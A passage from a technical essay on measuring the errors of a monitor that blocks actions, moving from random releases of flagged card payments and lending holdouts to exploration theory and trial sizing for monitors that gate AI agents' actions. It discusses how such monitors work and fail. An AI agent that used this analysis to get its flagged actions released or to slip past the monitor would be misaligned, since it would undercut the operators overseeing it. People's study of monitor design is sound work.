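The calculation leaves out payment C because its outcome is unknown. The remaining payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, and fraud accounts for 5 of that, so the estimated precision is 5/9, or 56%. The total weight of all known fraud is 6, so the estimated recall is 5/6, or 83%.

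The weights work because they cancel the effect of the lottery on average. Let yᵢ be 1 if payment i is fraudulent and 0 if it is not, let pᵢ be its chance of going ahead, and let Zᵢ be 1 if it does go ahead. The estimate of total fraud is

F = Σᵢ Zᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

Since Zᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, the expected value of each term is pᵢ · yᵢ / pᵢ, which is yᵢ. The estimate therefore averages out to the true total over many repetitions of the lottery. This holds for any nonzero release probabilities, as long as the company knows them. For this purpose, Stripe records each payment's score, its release probability, what the ordinary rule would have done, and what the system did after the draw.

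### Testing many policies on the same releases

An ordinary A/B test compares two models by giving each a share of live traffic. Once a company has weighted outcomes, it can compare any number of models or cutoffs without running any of them. The four observed payments in the table are enough to show how:

| Block above | Weight blocked | Fraud in that weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
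| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

In this example, raising the cutoff to 62 would avoid the wrong blocks without letting more fraud through. Four payments are too few to support that conclusion, but the calculation is the same for four million. Netflix uses the method for a much less risky choice, which promotional material to show members for each title. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), the company logs the exact probability of each random choice and uses the weighted results to compare new models with the current one.

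The method has difficulty distinguishing candidates that perform almost equally well. *Beyond IPS* (2026) reports a test on a large advertising system in which the top two candidates differed by an estimated 0.15% and swapped places in 24 of 50 random subsamples. The paper recommends choosing between them with a live A/B test. The reported test used estimated weights, but exact weights would not remove the sampling noise.

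Testing many candidates brings a further risk, the winner's curse. If a company tests a hundred equally good rules on the same set of released payments, the rule with the best result will have come out ahead mostly by chance, and it will do worse in use. The company can guard against this by checking that rule on newly released payments. The old payments also can't show how criminals would respond to a new rule, because the criminals who made them faced the old one.

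### When thieves try again

Inverse probability weighting does not require payments to be unrelated, but the company's error estimates do, and so does its control over how much fraud it permits. Manapat points out that a thief whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. If every attempt gets its own 5% chance, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a lottery lets through one blocked payment in twenty, a thief has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. Among thieves who keep trying, the lottery therefore lets through far more than the intended one in twenty.

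The count of fraud is also misleading. Suppose each thief stops after one success or twenty failures, which takes 12.8 attempts on average. The weighted estimate is also 12.8 frauds per thief, because 64% of thieves succeed and each success counts 20 times. This correctly counts attempts, but without the monitor each thief would have stolen only once. A company that multiplied the estimate by the price of a television would overstate the value of its monitor almost thirteenfold.

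Manapat's solution is to make one random draw per payment session and use it to release or block every attempt in that session. A persistent thief then has a 5% chance of getting through, however many times they retry, and each released thief represents twenty thieves. But a thief who can open a new session with a different card gets another draw, so the company has to link attempts by whatever they share, such as a device or an account.

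In experiments described in *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023), the food delivery company Deliveroo randomized by user rather than by payment. One group remained subject to a rule that triggers 3DS, an extra identity check for card payments, while another was exempt. Deliveroo still lists choosing the unit of randomization as a difficulty. Overlapping rules are another, since a user exempt from one rule may face the same check under another.

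Automated attacks make the problem much larger. In card testing, criminals use a script to try small payments on thousands of stolen card numbers and see which still work. Stripe reports that new rate limits blocked nearly 40 million such transactions in a single year. If a script tried 10,000 cards against a filter that randomly released 5% of the payments it would have blocked, and there were no other defenses, about 500 attempts would get through. A company that runs a holdout therefore needs to keep its rate limits on for everyone, including the released sessions.

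### When one payment moves the estimate

Stripe also tried to track precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, but the first results fluctuated because release probabilities fell steeply as scores rose. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 payments that score 100, each released payment has a weight of 10,000.

Suppose the other releases in the window stand for 80,000 frauds and 20,000 legitimate payments, so the estimated precision is 80%. Then the system releases one payment with a score of 100, and it turns out to be legitimate. That payment stands for 10,000 legitimate payments, so the estimate drops to 80,000 out of 110,000, or 73%. It stays low until the payment leaves the window 90 days later, then jumps back, although the model has not changed.

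In the formula for F, a fraudulent payment contributes (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ to the variance of the estimate. This is 19 when the release probability pᵢ is 1 in 20 and 9,999 when it is 1 in 10,000. Saving money by rarely releasing the most obvious fraud therefore makes the estimates less stable, and a company has to decide how much stability to give up for the savings. Manapat advises considering the shape of the curve and whether there is enough data to support it.

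Manapat recommends bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded payments, with repeats allowed, recalculates precision and recall, and does this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the results vary. This works well with millions of ordinary payments but can understate the uncertainty due to rare ones. If the window contains no legitimate payment with a weight of 10,000, none of the 1,000 samples will contain one either, and the error bars will be too narrow.

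Another option is to cap the weights. *Beyond IPS* uses a cap of 20, which would prevent any one payment from dominating the estimate. But a payment that should count 10,000 times would then count only 20 times, so the estimate would be steady but would undercount the payments that the company releases least often.

### Holdouts in current use

Stripe still experiments on live payments. According to *Transaction risk prevention*, part of its current documentation, Stripe changes the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments" to measure false positives and recall and to collect data for new models. Scores now run from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or above, so changing a score from 80 to 60 would let a payment through.

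Businesses can also run holdouts on their own rules. In a guide to Radar, Stripe suggests letting a small amount of traffic past a blocking rule, chosen at random or from known customers. It recommends writing the exception into the blocking rule itself so that all other blocks still apply, because a separate rule allowing the payment would override them.

Some companies exempt a control group, typically 1% of traffic, from all rules, models and manual review, as Chen Zamir describes in *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*. They use this group to measure the value of the whole system. In Manapat's million payments, such a group would include about 1,000 that the model would have blocked, 800 of them fraudulent. Zamir considers the method practical only for companies with enough traffic to get an answer in reasonable time and enough money to absorb the loss. Smaller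 companies can have investigators review a sample of blocked payments, or look for blocked customers who later return and pay without trouble.

Recent research also looks for ways to avoid random releases. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested a language model on 16,140 payments from a production system at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The model rates each payment from 1 to 5, and any payment rated 4 or 5 is blocked. A second component proposes corrections each week, such as blocking certain payments rated 3 or allowing certain payments rated 4. Chargebacks reveal missed fraud among the 3s, but nobody learns whether the blocked 4s were fraudulent, so Tan and colleagues estimate their risk from similar 3s that went through.

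With a model from Anthropic, the corrections raised the share of fraud dollars caught by 19.3 percentage points and precision by 5.4 points. Tan and colleagues think the first gain was larger because missed fraud provides direct evidence, while decisions to clear a payment depend on the substitute. Using that substitute means assuming that a group of 3s resembles the 4s, even though the model rated them differently. The researchers checked the substitute against known outcomes in their test data, but a company that blocks every 4 would not have such outcomes for the new payments it blocks.

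### What lenders learn from random approvals

Lenders face the same gap, because they never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of the randomly approved loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved as usual.

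Selection may not explain the whole gap. The data set contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been about 58%. The most likely explanation is that the data set includes too few rejections, since Monedo historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applications. The random sample may also differ in other ways.

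The random approvals allowed Kozodoi and colleagues to test methods that don't require random approvals. They used each method to predict how well a scoring model would rank the random sample by risk, as measured by the AUROC. Predictions based only on accepted loans were off by about 0.123. Reweighting the accepted loans to resemble all applicants did no better, with an error of 0.128. The weights were estimates, and reweighting can't supply information about applicants unlike anyone the lender accepted. A third method included the rejected applicants and filled in their outcomes at random, using default probabilities based on prior knowledge such as existing scores. Its error was 0.011. A lender could use this method without approving anyone at random, but Kozodoi and colleagues needed the 1,967 random approvals to show that it worked at Monedo.

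Some lenders reject every applicant in certain groups, which leaves no basis for weighting because those applicants' release probability is zero. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines the 2012 records of the online lender LendingClub, which issued no loans to applicants with recorded credit scores below 660. These applicants made up 46% of the 390,644 applications.

Guessing the missing outcomes can make a lender's model worse without the lender noticing. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when lenders repeatedly retrain models on guessed outcomes for rejected applicants, accuracy can rise while recall collapses. Such errors also harm some rejected applicants. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) argues that a lender that never tests its cutoff may keep it too high and turn away creditworthy people,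 particularly from minority groups. Approving a holdout of applicants below the cutoff can correct this and benefits the creditworthy people in it, though the lender loses money on those who default.

### Who pays for released fraud

Payment companies can tolerate deliberately letting some fraud through mainly because the loss is money. A company can estimate the loss beforehand, set a monthly limit and compensate whoever bears it, though a refund doesn't make up for the time a cardholder spends disputing the charge. The company also learns fairly soon which payments were fraudulent. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) notes that chargebacks can come months after a payment, which is slow for a company trying to stop a new attack but soon enough to correct a holdout that costs more than expected.

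The company that decides to release blocked payments may not be the one that pays for the fraud. Manapat's budget sounds like a payment company's own money, but Stripe tells businesses that they are "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. Unless Stripe exempts payments it released on purpose, a shop could lose a television to improve a model that serves every other shop on the network. The shop would benefit from the better model too, but no more than a similar shop that lost nothing.

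Insurance can shift fraud losses away from the business. Under Stripe's *Chargeback Protection Terms*, Stripe covers fraud disputes on eligible payments up to a limit. But the business remains "fully responsible" if a payment exceeds a set threshold and the business tells Stripe to proceed anyway. Likewise, a shop that adds a random exception to its own rule knows what it is risking and benefits from what it learns.

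Two problems remain even if the payment company reimburses every shop. A chargeback can carry a fee, and card networks count it when they monitor businesses for high levels of fraud, so the company would have to cover the fee and make sure its experiment did not put a shop over a limit. The thief also keeps the television and learns that the stolen card works.

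## Exploration: learning from cases one would otherwise refuse

Stripe releases some payments it expects to be fraudulent because their outcomes improve its later decisions. Researchers call this exploration, which means choosing an option that looks worse now to learn something that improves later choices. Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best on the evidence so far. The standard model of the conflict between them is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* describes a gambler who wants to make as much money as possible from several machines that may pay out at different rates. Testing a doubtful machine uses coins that the gambler could have put into the machine that has paid best so far.

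The usual measure of performance is regret, which Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) define in *Conservative Bandits* as the reward from always playing the best machine minus the reward the player actually got. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the player is failing to learn. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

### Apple tasting

An operator whose monitor blocks actions has less to learn from than the gambler. The closest model is apple tasting, which Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, trace to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. A learner, which can be a person or a program, receives apples one at a time and either tastes each one or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one, but the learner finds out only about the apples it tastes. For a monitor, the simplest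 version looks like this:

| Decision | Loss if the action is harmful | Loss if the action is harmless | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 0 | Whether the action was harmful |
| Block | 0 | 1 | Nothing |

A gambler always sees the result of the machine they played. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, point out that apple tasting gives the learner more feedback than this when it allows an action and less when it blocks one. Allowing an action reveals both its loss and the loss that blocking it would have caused. Blocking reveals neither, so the learner incurs losses it never sees.

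With the losses in the table, allowing the action is better whenever the chance of harm is below 50%. The cutoff falls to 1% when the loss from harm is 99 times the loss from a wrong block.

### How caution becomes permanent

Suppose a class of actions, such as commands that clear a shared cache, is harmful 20% of the time. The average loss is 0.2 for allowing an action and 0.8 for blocking one, so each block adds 0.6 to the regret. A learner that starts with no estimate of the harm rate allows the first two actions, then blocks the class if more than half of the actions allowed so far did harm. There is a 4% chance that both of the first two do harm. The learner then blocks the class permanently, because blocking produces no evidence that could change its estimate. After 10,000 more actions, the regret is 6,000.

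An unlucky run can also come later, which raises the total risk from 4% to 13%, the chance that harmful outcomes outnumber harmless ones at some point from the second try on. The learner does correct the opposite mistake. If a class is harmful 80% of the time but the first two tries happen to go well, the learner keeps allowing it, sees the damage and changes course. One-sided feedback therefore makes excessive caution last longer than excessive leniency.

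The same problem occurs outside apple tasting. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) cites results on pricing in which a seller who always charges the price that looks best can settle permanently on a wrong one. An operator that has blocked a class of actions since its first day has no outcomes from that class to learn from. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites a finding by Kilbertus and colleagues that a fixed cutoff of this kind may make every later policy trained on its data worse than necessary.

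### Rules for exploring

The simplest solution is to allow a fixed random share of the cases that look bad, as Stripe did with its flat 5%. Over 10,000 actions, that would give about 500 outcomes from the wrongly blocked class, which is plenty to reveal the error. But the rule also keeps releasing actions from classes that are rightly blocked. In a class that is harmful 80% of the time, each release adds 0.6 to the expected loss, so an operator should lower the share as evidence accumulates.

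Another rule is optimism under uncertainty, which judges each option by the best case consistent with the evidence. After two harmful outcomes in two tries, a 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 16% to 100%. The lower end is below 50%, so the optimistic learner keeps allowing the class. It would take six harmful outcomes in a row from the start to push the lower end above 50%, and in a class with a 20% harm rate the chance of that is one in 15,625. The drawback is that the learner lets through every action in a dangerous class until it has enough evidence to block the class. Optimism is also a poor basis for measurement because the same evidence always leads to the same decision. The release probability is therefore either one or zero, and inverse probability weighting has no observed outcomes to reweight for the blocked cases.

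Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids both extremes. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible harm rates, draws one rate from it at random, and acts as if that rate were true. If every rate was initially equally likely, two harmful outcomes in two tries leave a 12.5% chance of drawing a rate below 50%, so the learner releases the next action with that probability. After ten harmful outcomes in a row, the probability is one in 2,048. Releases automatically become rarer as harmful outcomes accumulate, and the operator can calculate and record each release probability.

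No learning method avoids mistakes entirely. Raman and colleagues prove that, when some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly, the best possible learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds stays constant, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the set. Growth like √T does not occur when the learner sees every true label. If exactly one kind of action among infinitely many is harmful, the learner can allow everything and make only one mistake. The problem is harder if exactly one kind is harmless. With full feedback, the learner could block everything until a single mistake revealed the exception. With one-sided feedback, it has to allow some actions to find the exception, and its expected mistakes grow like √T. The more precise the monitor is, the closer flagged actions come to this harder case.

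A learner can explore without randomness. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that a learner without randomness can learn everything a randomized one can. It makes only slightly more mistakes when some rule is perfect, but many more when even the best rule errs often. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order in which it considers the cases, which reduces the number of mistakes it must make for some sets of rules. If no rule is perfect, though, the learner's regret (its mistakes beyond those of the best rule) still grows at least roughly like √T. An operator with a queue of held actions could choose which ones to try first, but would probably still need many tries.

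### Lenient first, stricter later

Wei works out the best policy for a simple form of the selective labels problem, in which all cases are alike and the decision-maker values future outcomes somewhat less than present ones. The decision-maker should accept cases while the estimated success rate is above a cutoff that rises with the number of observations. The cutoff is lower early on because each outcome then does more to inform later decisions. After the first rejection, the decision-maker should reject all later cases, since rejections produce no new evidence.

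A small example shows how much leniency this can justify. Suppose an operator believes that a new class of actions is either always harmful or always harmless, so one try settles the matter. Allowing an action gains one unit if it is harmless and loses one unit if it is harmful. If the operator counts only the first action, the try is worthwhile when the chance that the class is harmless exceeds 50%. Now suppose the operator also counts later actions, valuing each at 99% of the one before it. If the class is harmless, allowing it gains 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 units. If it is harmful, the operator loses one unit and stops. The try is then worthwhile if the chance that the class is harmless exceeds one in 101. But if a harmful action loses 1,000 units, that chance has to exceed about 91%.

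The result changes if the operator cares only about the average over an endless future. Wei proves that the best policy then always keeps some chance of accepting, whatever the evidence so far. Any finite loss from learning disappears in an infinite average. The discounted version, which allows exploration to end, is the better guide for a monitor that will be used for a few months.

### An exploring algorithm in hiring

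In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested exploration on the records of a large American company that rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone. They trained two algorithms on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom recruiters had interviewed, then had each algorithm choose as many people to interview from 39,947 later applicants as the recruiters had. The conventional algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm used optimism, adding a bonus for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the data.

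| Who selected the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

Exploration found many promising applicants whom the company would have passed over, but its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the conventional algorithm's. The study covered 16 months and does not show that exploration raised the hiring rate in the long run. The researchers note that a conventional algorithm may do as well or better when it starts with rich data and the qualities that predict success are stable.

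The algorithms also never ran live. For applicants who got no interview, the researchers used the reweighted outcomes of similar applicants who did. They used the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters to check for hidden selection, and found little sign of it. The algorithms could learn only from applicants the recruiters had actually interviewed, which slowed down the one that explored.

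Hiring is well suited to exploration because interviewing a weak candidate wastes only a few hours, and the company still decides afterward whether to make an offer. Letting a flagged action through is comparable only if later safeguards can still prevent the damage.

### Do the premises hold for AI agents?

Regret guarantees usually assume that losses have a known limit. Bastani and colleagues state this assumption and call it standard. An operator can meet it by releasing only actions whose effects are limited, such as changes inside a disposable copy of a project. For an agent with access to customer data or production systems, a limit may exist but be too high for the guarantee to be useful, because √T guarantees scale with the largest possible loss. If that loss is 5,000 hours of work, then over 10,000 actions the guarantee is on the order of 100 × 5,000, or 500,000 hours. Wrongly blocking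 all 10,000 actions, at fifteen minutes each, would lose only 2,500 hours, so the guarantee, though valid, gives the operator no reason to explore.

The basic models also assume that the learner can recover from a mistake. A bad round causes some loss, but the next round offers the same choices. Bastani and colleagues mention an exception from marketing, where one inappropriate advertisement can lose a customer permanently. AI agents take both reversible and irreversible actions. A programmer can undo an edit to a file under version control, and an administrator can restore a deleted table if a recent backup exists, but nobody can recall a password that an agent has posted publicly. The assumption therefore holds only for some classes of action, and an operator has to identify them before releasing anything.

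The independence assumption fails more often. Bastani and colleagues assume that each case is drawn independently from the same population, and they suggest trials for non-infectious diseases as a suitable use. But thousands of agent sessions may run on the same model, read the same poisoned web page, or retry the same command. If the outcomes of 100 releases have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as nine independent outcomes. Some theories, such as apple tasting, drop the assumption and let an adversary choose the cases. Their guarantees are weaker and are measured against the best fixed rule for the cases that actually arrived, so they exclude the harm from any attacks that the learner's leniency attracted.

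The last premise is that conditions stay the same long enough for the company to use what it learns. AI companies replace models and monitors every few months. If a class of actions comes up five times a day and the model stays in service for 90 days, letting through 1% of the 450 actions gives the company four or five outcomes to learn from. At 1,000 actions a day, the same share gives it 900. Exploration can therefore be worthwhile for common actions within the life of one model, but rarely for unusual ones. Some knowledge carries over to the next model, such as what happens when a certain cache is cleared, because that depends mostly on the company's computers. Whether the agent notices and repairs the mistake depends on the model, so the company may have to learn that again.

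A changing harm rate can also bias the measurement if the operator changes the release rate at the same time. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) warns of this problem in experiments that change their assignment shares midway. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 actions in each of two weeks. In the first week, 20% are harmful and the operator releases 10% of the flagged actions. In the second, a new model arrives, 40% are harmful, and the operator releases 50%. Of the 600 released actions, 220 do harm, or 37%, although the true rate over both weeks is 30%. Weighting each released action according to its probability of release corrects this figure, but it doesn't predict how the next model will behave. *AExGym* (2024) notes that the strong guarantees for bandit algorithms hold in idealized settings with many chances to change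 the allocation.

### Conservative bandits and a baseline of blocking

Researchers have tried to make exploration safer by capping its cost. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that suspects it could improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point along the way. In their conservative bandit, the learner has a familiar default option with average reward μ₀. After every round t, its total expected reward must satisfy

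total reward ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

where α is the tolerated shortfall, here 0.1. The difference between the two sides is a budget. Each round of playing the default adds αμ₀ to it, and exploring a poor option draws it down. With μ₀ = 0.5, a default round adds 0.05. Trying an option that turns out to be worthless costs 0.45, so the learner needs nine default rounds to pay for one such try.

Their algorithm first picks the option that looks best on an optimistic estimate, then checks on a pessimistic estimate whether trying it could exceed the budget. If so, it plays the default instead. The cap adds regret in proportion to 1/(αμ₀), and Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid added regret of about this size. The added regret is modest for a website with steady revenue, but it grows without limit as μ₀ approaches zero.

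If reward means useful work completed, a monitor that blocks every flagged action has a baseline reward close to zero, because a blocked action produces none. The exploration budget then never grows, so the learner can't release even one action with a negative expected value. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) excludes this case by assuming that the default's reward is above zero.

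An operator could count the harm that blocking prevents as a gain, but the size of the safety budget would then depend on a guess, because that harm is what the operator is trying to measure. The operator could instead count the value of the whole system, including the actions the monitor allows. In the earlier example, the monitor sees 50,000 actions a day. If each harmless action it allows saves one minute of work, the total saved is 815 hours a day. Subtracting 500 hours of damage from the 100 harmful actions it misses leaves 315 hours, and one percent of that is about three hours. Releasing a random flagged action loses 1.85 hours on average, so the budget would cover fewer than two releases a day. This accounting still lets time saved for the agent's user offset damage that may fall on somebody else.

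Stricter caps leave less room for exploration. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of every round to stay near the baseline, so good rounds can't offset bad ones. An even stricter rule would require that the learner's actual results never fall below the baseline's, which *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls desirable in principle but impossible to achieve. A learner that stays at the baseline is safe in this sense, but it learns little. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that data generated by the baseline policy may support good estimates only in a limited region, even if they reveal the baseline's own reward precisely.

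### Who bears the cost of exploration

The mathematics adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues object that systems that experiment on their own are already spreading to services that large populations depend on, such as transportation and healthcare. They argue that these systems raise ethical questions that ordinary website experiments do not, and that some of the common remedies are hard to apply to them. A later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, complains that AI systems constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after its scandals. Its examples include biometric and payment systems tried out in refugee camps.

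Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, formalize part of this concern. They describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who is given an option that looks worse so that the others can benefit. They also show that one group's presence can harm another. In an example inspired by driving directions, a standard optimistic algorithm serves a minority almost perfectly when it runs on the minority alone, but its errors for them keep accumulating when the majority's data are added. In a slight variation, the majority's data help the minority instead, and no algorithm can get the better result in every case.

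Raghavan and colleagues and Bastani and colleagues both argue that exploration is sometimes unnecessary. If cases vary enough, a learner that always takes the option that looks best will still try every option, because each looks best for some cases. Bastani and colleagues cite a test on 524 data sets in which this approach beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. Their Greedy-First rule starts without exploration and adds it only when a statistical test indicates that learning has stalled. An operator could likewise check what allowed actions reveal about similar flagged ones before deliberately letting any flagged actions through.

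This relief does not extend to types of action that the monitor blocks in every context. Those cases never vary enough to make allowing look like the best choice, so the learner sees no outcomes unless someone deliberately releases an action. Refusing to explore also harms people. Lenders who never test their cutoffs, for example, turn away creditworthy applicants. Bechavod and Roth warn that one-sided feedback can disguise past bias as well as amplify it. A monitor that always blocks a user's legitimate work puts that user in much the same position as those applicants, though a mistaken release can injure people who had no stake in the work.

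## How much harm a measurement must permit

Before releasing any flagged actions, an operator can calculate how much harm a holdout will have to permit. The amount depends mostly on how precise an answer the operator wants, and hardly at all on how rare the harm is.

### Counting harmful events

Suppose an operator releases n flagged actions and x of them do harm, so the estimated harm rate is x/n. If the harmful events are independent and fairly rare, their number varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about √x. The relative error is that figure divided by x, or 1/√x. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so estimating the rate to within a fraction δ takes

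x = (1.96/δ)²

harmful events. An interval of plus or minus 50% needs about 15, one of 20% needs 96, and one of 10% needs 384. The number of releases does not appear in the formula. If the harm is ten times rarer, the trial takes ten times as many releases, but the operator still has to let 96 harmful actions happen.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The distances below assume that the cars are exactly as safe as human drivers.

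| Outcome | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed for ±20% | Events over that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 8.8 billion | 96 |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 125 million | 96 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 51 million | 97 |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 400 years to cover the distance in the top row.

The formula is an approximation, and Kalra and Paddock recommend it only for more than 30 events. With 15 events, an exact interval runs from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it. Measuring common harms requires somewhat fewer events. If 40% of released actions are harmful, 58 harmful events in 144 releases give the 20% interval. Unequal weights and correlated outcomes raise the number required.

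An operator that only has to choose between blocking and allowing may need to permit much less harm than this. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to show that cars are safer than people, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. If the cars' death rate is 20% lower, the test takes 11 billion miles and about 99 deaths. If it is 5% lower, the test takes 215 billion miles and about 2,200 deaths. By the same formula, about six deaths would be enough if the cars' death rate were half the human one, though the approximation is rough at such small numbers. So an operator can often tell from a handful of harmful events that a class of actions is much safer than it needs to be. When the harm rate is close to the acceptable limit, the operator has to permit more harm to decide, but a wrong decision also matters less per action.

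### What a trial with no harm establishes

Some trials will end without any harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent releases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n releases without harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 3,000 releases, the bound is 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

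If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, releasing 3,000 actions causes three harmful events on average, with only a 5% chance of causing none. To rule out a given harm rate, an operator has to release enough actions that about three would cause harm if that were the true rate.

If 3,000 released actions cause no harm, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that similar actions under similar conditions cause harm less than once in 1,000 times. With 1,000 flagged actions a day, there could still be nearly one harmful event a day. The bound applies only to the mixture of actions in the trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that analysts can apply the rule to subgroups, but each subgroup has a smaller n. If only 30 of the 3,000 releases involved credentials, the bound for credentials is about 1 in 10.

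The operator also has to notice harm when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. If an operator detects only half of the harmful outcomes, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. Harm may also occur months after the trial ends, for example when an intruder uses a leaked password.

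Clean results provide much more evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test without failures should shift belief from a given harm rate toward half that rate. By Kaur's formula, 3,000 clean releases multiply the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 by about 4.5. They multiply the odds that it is 1 in 200,000 rather than 1 in 100,000 by only 1.015, so an operator learns almost nothing about harms that rare.

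*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that it can backfire to be cautious by using the upper bound as the estimate in later decisions. Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000 and a wrong block costs $5. At the bound of 1 in 1,000, allowing an action costs $10 on average, so the operator keeps blocking. But if the operator thought every harm rate equally likely before the trial, the average rate after 3,000 releases without harm is about 1 in 3,000. Allowing an action then costs about $3.33 on average, so blocking is more expensive. The paper recommends using all prior knowledge, which for a monitor would include human reviewers' judgments of the flagged actions.

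### What the trial costs and when it pays

The same precision has very different prices for different kinds of harm. The costs here are invented.

| Harm | Cost of each | Trial with 15 events (±50%) | Trial with 96 events (±20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost file | $20 | $300 | $1,920 |
| Leaked credential | $50,000 | $750,000 | $4.8 million |
| Death | No agreed price | 15 deaths | 96 deaths |

Whether a price is worth paying depends on what the operator will do with the answer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, raise the same question for self-driving cars, where accepting smaller risks in the short term may bring larger gains later. For a monitor, the trial pays for itself if

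m · c < N · g

Here m is the number of releases, and c is the average loss from releasing an action instead of blocking it. N is the number of similar actions the monitor will flag while it remains in use, and g is the expected gain per flagged action from better decisions. A trial adds nothing to g if it doesn't change the operator's decision, and the chance of a misleading result reduces g.

For lost files, the condition is easy to meet. Suppose a wrong block costs $10 and the operator thinks a class of cleanup commands is equally likely to be harmful 10% or 70% of the time. Blocking is the better choice for now, because each release loses $2 on average. Fifty releases therefore cost about $100, after which the operator will almost certainly know which rate is correct. If it is 10%, the operator stops blocking and gains $7 per action. The chance of that is even, so g is $3.50, and the trial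 pays for itself after 29 more actions.

Now suppose the harm is a leaked credential, and the operator thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, blocking wastes $5 per action; at the higher rate, it saves $40. The operator plans 3,000 releases and will stop blocking only if none of them causes a leak. The trial costs $52,500 on average. A clean result has a 74% chance at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher one, so

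g = 0.5 × 0.74 × $5 − 0.5 × 0.05 × $40 = $0.85

The trial breaks even after roughly 60,000 further actions. Ending it at the first leak cuts the expected cost to about $12,500 and the break-even point to about 15,000 actions. Reaching that point takes 15 days if the class comes up 1,000 times a day, but four years if it comes up ten times a day, and the operator will have replaced the monitor long before four years pass.

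Outcomes may also help train a better monitor, which would raise g. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) reports that guardrails trained on the results of an agent's actions were more accurate than guardrails trained on proxies for harm. But the experiments took place in simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance, so they are also evidence that developers can collect some useful outcomes without hurting anyone.

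When the harm is death, the condition gives a clear answer only if the trial could also save lives. A trial that permits 15 deaths might prevent more than 15 later ones, though the people who died would not be the people it saved. If better decisions would only save programmers' time, someone has to decide how many hours are worth a life, which can't be determined statistically.

### Disasters that the trial never sees

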